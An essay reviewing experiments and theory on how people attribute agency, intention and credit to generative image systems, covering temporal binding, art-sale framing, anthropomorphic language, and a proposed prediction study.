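The new picture appeared 200, 450 or 700 milliseconds after the participant's click. Participants estimated this delay and then rated how strongly they felt they had created the picture. The estimates measured temporal binding, the tendency to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. If someone judges a delay of 450 milliseconds to be 350, the binding is 100 milliseconds. Researchers use temporal binding as an indirect sign of the sense of agency people have before they reflect on what happened.

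Abstract pictures produced more binding than changed or distorted ones, but the experiment didn't confirm a difference between abstract and realistic pictures. The ratings, by contrast, were highest for realistic pictures and lowest for abstract ones, with changed and distorted pictures in between. Participants therefore took more credit for a picture the closer it came to what they might expect, although they had clicked inside a marked area in the same way every time.

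The binding result is hard to interpret because attention and arousal also affect how people perceive time, and a lion that dissolves into coloured shapes is startling. The ratings are easier to interpret, but participants may just have judged how different the new picture looked from the old one.

Didion and colleagues didn't ask whether the program had wanted the result, so it remains a guess that people go from "I didn't do that" to "it meant to do that." They do cite an experiment by Tajima and others in which people tended to attribute correct results to themselves and incorrect ones to the system.

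When a user drags a lion's nose down in a generated picture, the lion can turn into a fox. The researchers explain that this can happen if many of the training pictures with a nose near the bottom of the frame show foxes. A user who sees the change might mistakenly think that the program had an idea of its own.

*Who did it?* used an older kind of network and no prompts, but something similar happens with newer tools. *Exploring Instant Photography using Generative AI* (2026) studied people using a camera that generates pictures. Participants pointed the camera, chose a model, gave a prompt and pressed the button each time, yet whether the output seemed helpful or disruptive depended on the picture they had imagined.

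### Buttons, personas and descriptions

Didion and colleagues say that most interfaces for generative AI follow a "genie metaphor", which presents the system as someone to talk to instead of a tool to use. Some interfaces also use words for mental activity. Midjourney's users start a picture with the command "/imagine", and Stability AI's DreamStudio had a button labelled "Dream", though a button labelled "Render" could start the same computation.

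Some projects also give the system an artist's persona, as Botto's makers do when they call it an autonomous artist. The portrait *Edmond de Belamy* has an algebraic formula as its signature. Christie's told the public that the portrait "is not the product of a human mind", and it sold for more than 40 times its $10,000 estimate.

*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used the sale to study how people assign responsibility. In the first study, people read about a similar artwork and answered four questions about how humanlike the AI seemed. Those who rated the AI as more humanlike than the median gave it an average responsibility rating of 4.75, compared with 3.03 from the rest.

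That result could mean only that some people are more generous to machines, so the second study varied how the AI was described. Some participants read about a tool that a human artist used, and others about an AI artist that acted by itself. The second description led people to assign more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who created the learning algorithm, and less to the artist who used it. When participants divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans involved, it also shifted money from the artist to the technologist.

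Under both descriptions, participants held the artist most accountable, followed by the curator who selected the picture, the technologist, and the people whose work had trained the system. Each one's share of the accountability differed between the descriptions. Epstein and colleagues point out that the "agent" description presented the AI as acting more independently and also used more humanlike language, so either could have caused the difference.

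A more recent experiment suggests that anthropomorphic language alone does little to change how people see AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had people in the US read articles about language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

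Before and after reading, 815 participants answered questions such as who is responsible when AI causes harm. The choice of language had little or no immediate effect on their answers. A separate text that warned of AI's dangers did change people's views, so the method could detect a shift.

The two results are compatible if the people in the earlier study responded mainly to what the AI supposedly did, since Hou and colleagues changed only how the articles expressed the facts. People may also have had firmer opinions about AI by 2026. Neither experiment tested a button, but the later one gives some reason to doubt that the word "imagine" has much effect by itself, at least at first, though seeing it every day for a year might have more.

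### Reading a picture as someone's statement

Viewers look for a maker even without such cues. Dolese (2026) argues in *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* that audiences treat an artwork as the trace of a human performance and try to work out the intention behind it. This is usually sensible, since until recently a detailed painting of a harbour almost always came from a painter who meant to show one.

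Dolese's theoretical paper cites experiments in which people rated the same work as less intentional when they thought a machine had made it. The impression of intention therefore depends partly on what viewers believe about the maker, and those beliefs can't have come from the picture.

People may also see the user's intention in a generated picture. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024) describes a competition in which some participants made pictures with a generator and others judged them. The 432 participants thought making AI art takes creativity and effort, but not skill.

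The theorist W. J. T. Mitchell published several versions of an essay called "What Do Pictures Want?" from 1996 onwards. He wanted to shift attention from the meaning of pictures and the intentions of their makers to the desires of the pictures themselves. He knew that this sounds like magic. In his account, worshippers project life and consciousness into an image and then forget doing so, and modern viewers haven't entirely stopped doing this.

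*What Do AI-Generated Images Want?* (Wasielewski, 2025) argues that generated images want to be specific and concrete, because each one comes from the statistics of an enormous number of other pictures. When Wasielewski asked Midjourney for a school classroom with a hotel bed in it, the bed had bright blue sheets and colourful pillows, like a child's. A request for trick-or-treaters in Christmas costumes produced a child in what looked like an orange reindeer suit. Associations with classrooms and Halloween had influenced objects that should have been free of them.

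"Want" here means something close to "lack", as when a cook says that a soup wants salt. The bed lacks the plainness of a hotel bed, which can be true without the bed or Midjourney desiring anything. Wasielewski also says that generated images "want our water", referring to the water that data centres consume, and concludes that we can ask what the images want without treating them as humanlike.

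Mitchell's question is useful for thinking about how pictures affect people. A photograph of a burger can make someone hungry, and so can a generated one. But this effect depends on the picture and the viewer, so it doesn't show whether the maker wanted to make anyone hungry. An army that prints a recruitment poster wants recruits. If a generator happened to produce an identical poster from a vague prompt, it might persuade just as many people to enlist, even if no one had wanted recruits.

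### Whether ascribing aims helps people predict

The best defence of talking about what a generator wants is that it may help people predict the generator's output, as Dennett's intentional stance suggests. A user who thinks "it wants everyone to look pretty" may write a more detailed prompt for a plain face, without learning how reward models work.

The same habit can also mislead people. Someone who thinks of a diffusion model as stubborn may expect it to remember yesterday's complaint, which it can't. Researchers could test whether the habit helps more than it misleads by asking people to predict a generator's next picture, but none of the experiments described here did this.

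Researchers could directly test whether ascribing aims to an image generator helps people predict what it will draw. They would show all participants the same examples of its work and randomly divide the participants into three groups. One group would get a short description of what the generator is trying to achieve, another an equally short description of how its developers trained it, and the third no description. Everyone would then predict what it will draw for new prompts, including prompts that conflict with its defaults and cases where the researchers damage a half-finished picture. If the first group's predictions were the most accurate, that would show that ascribing aims helps.

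Researchers should repeat the test with a bare model, a tuned model and a product that plans. If the description of aims helped only with the planning product, it would probably reflect something about how that product works. If it helped equally with all three, people may just find aims easier to reason about than training data. As a check, researchers should also include the noise generator that filled in the grids, because no description of its aims should help anyone predict the next square.
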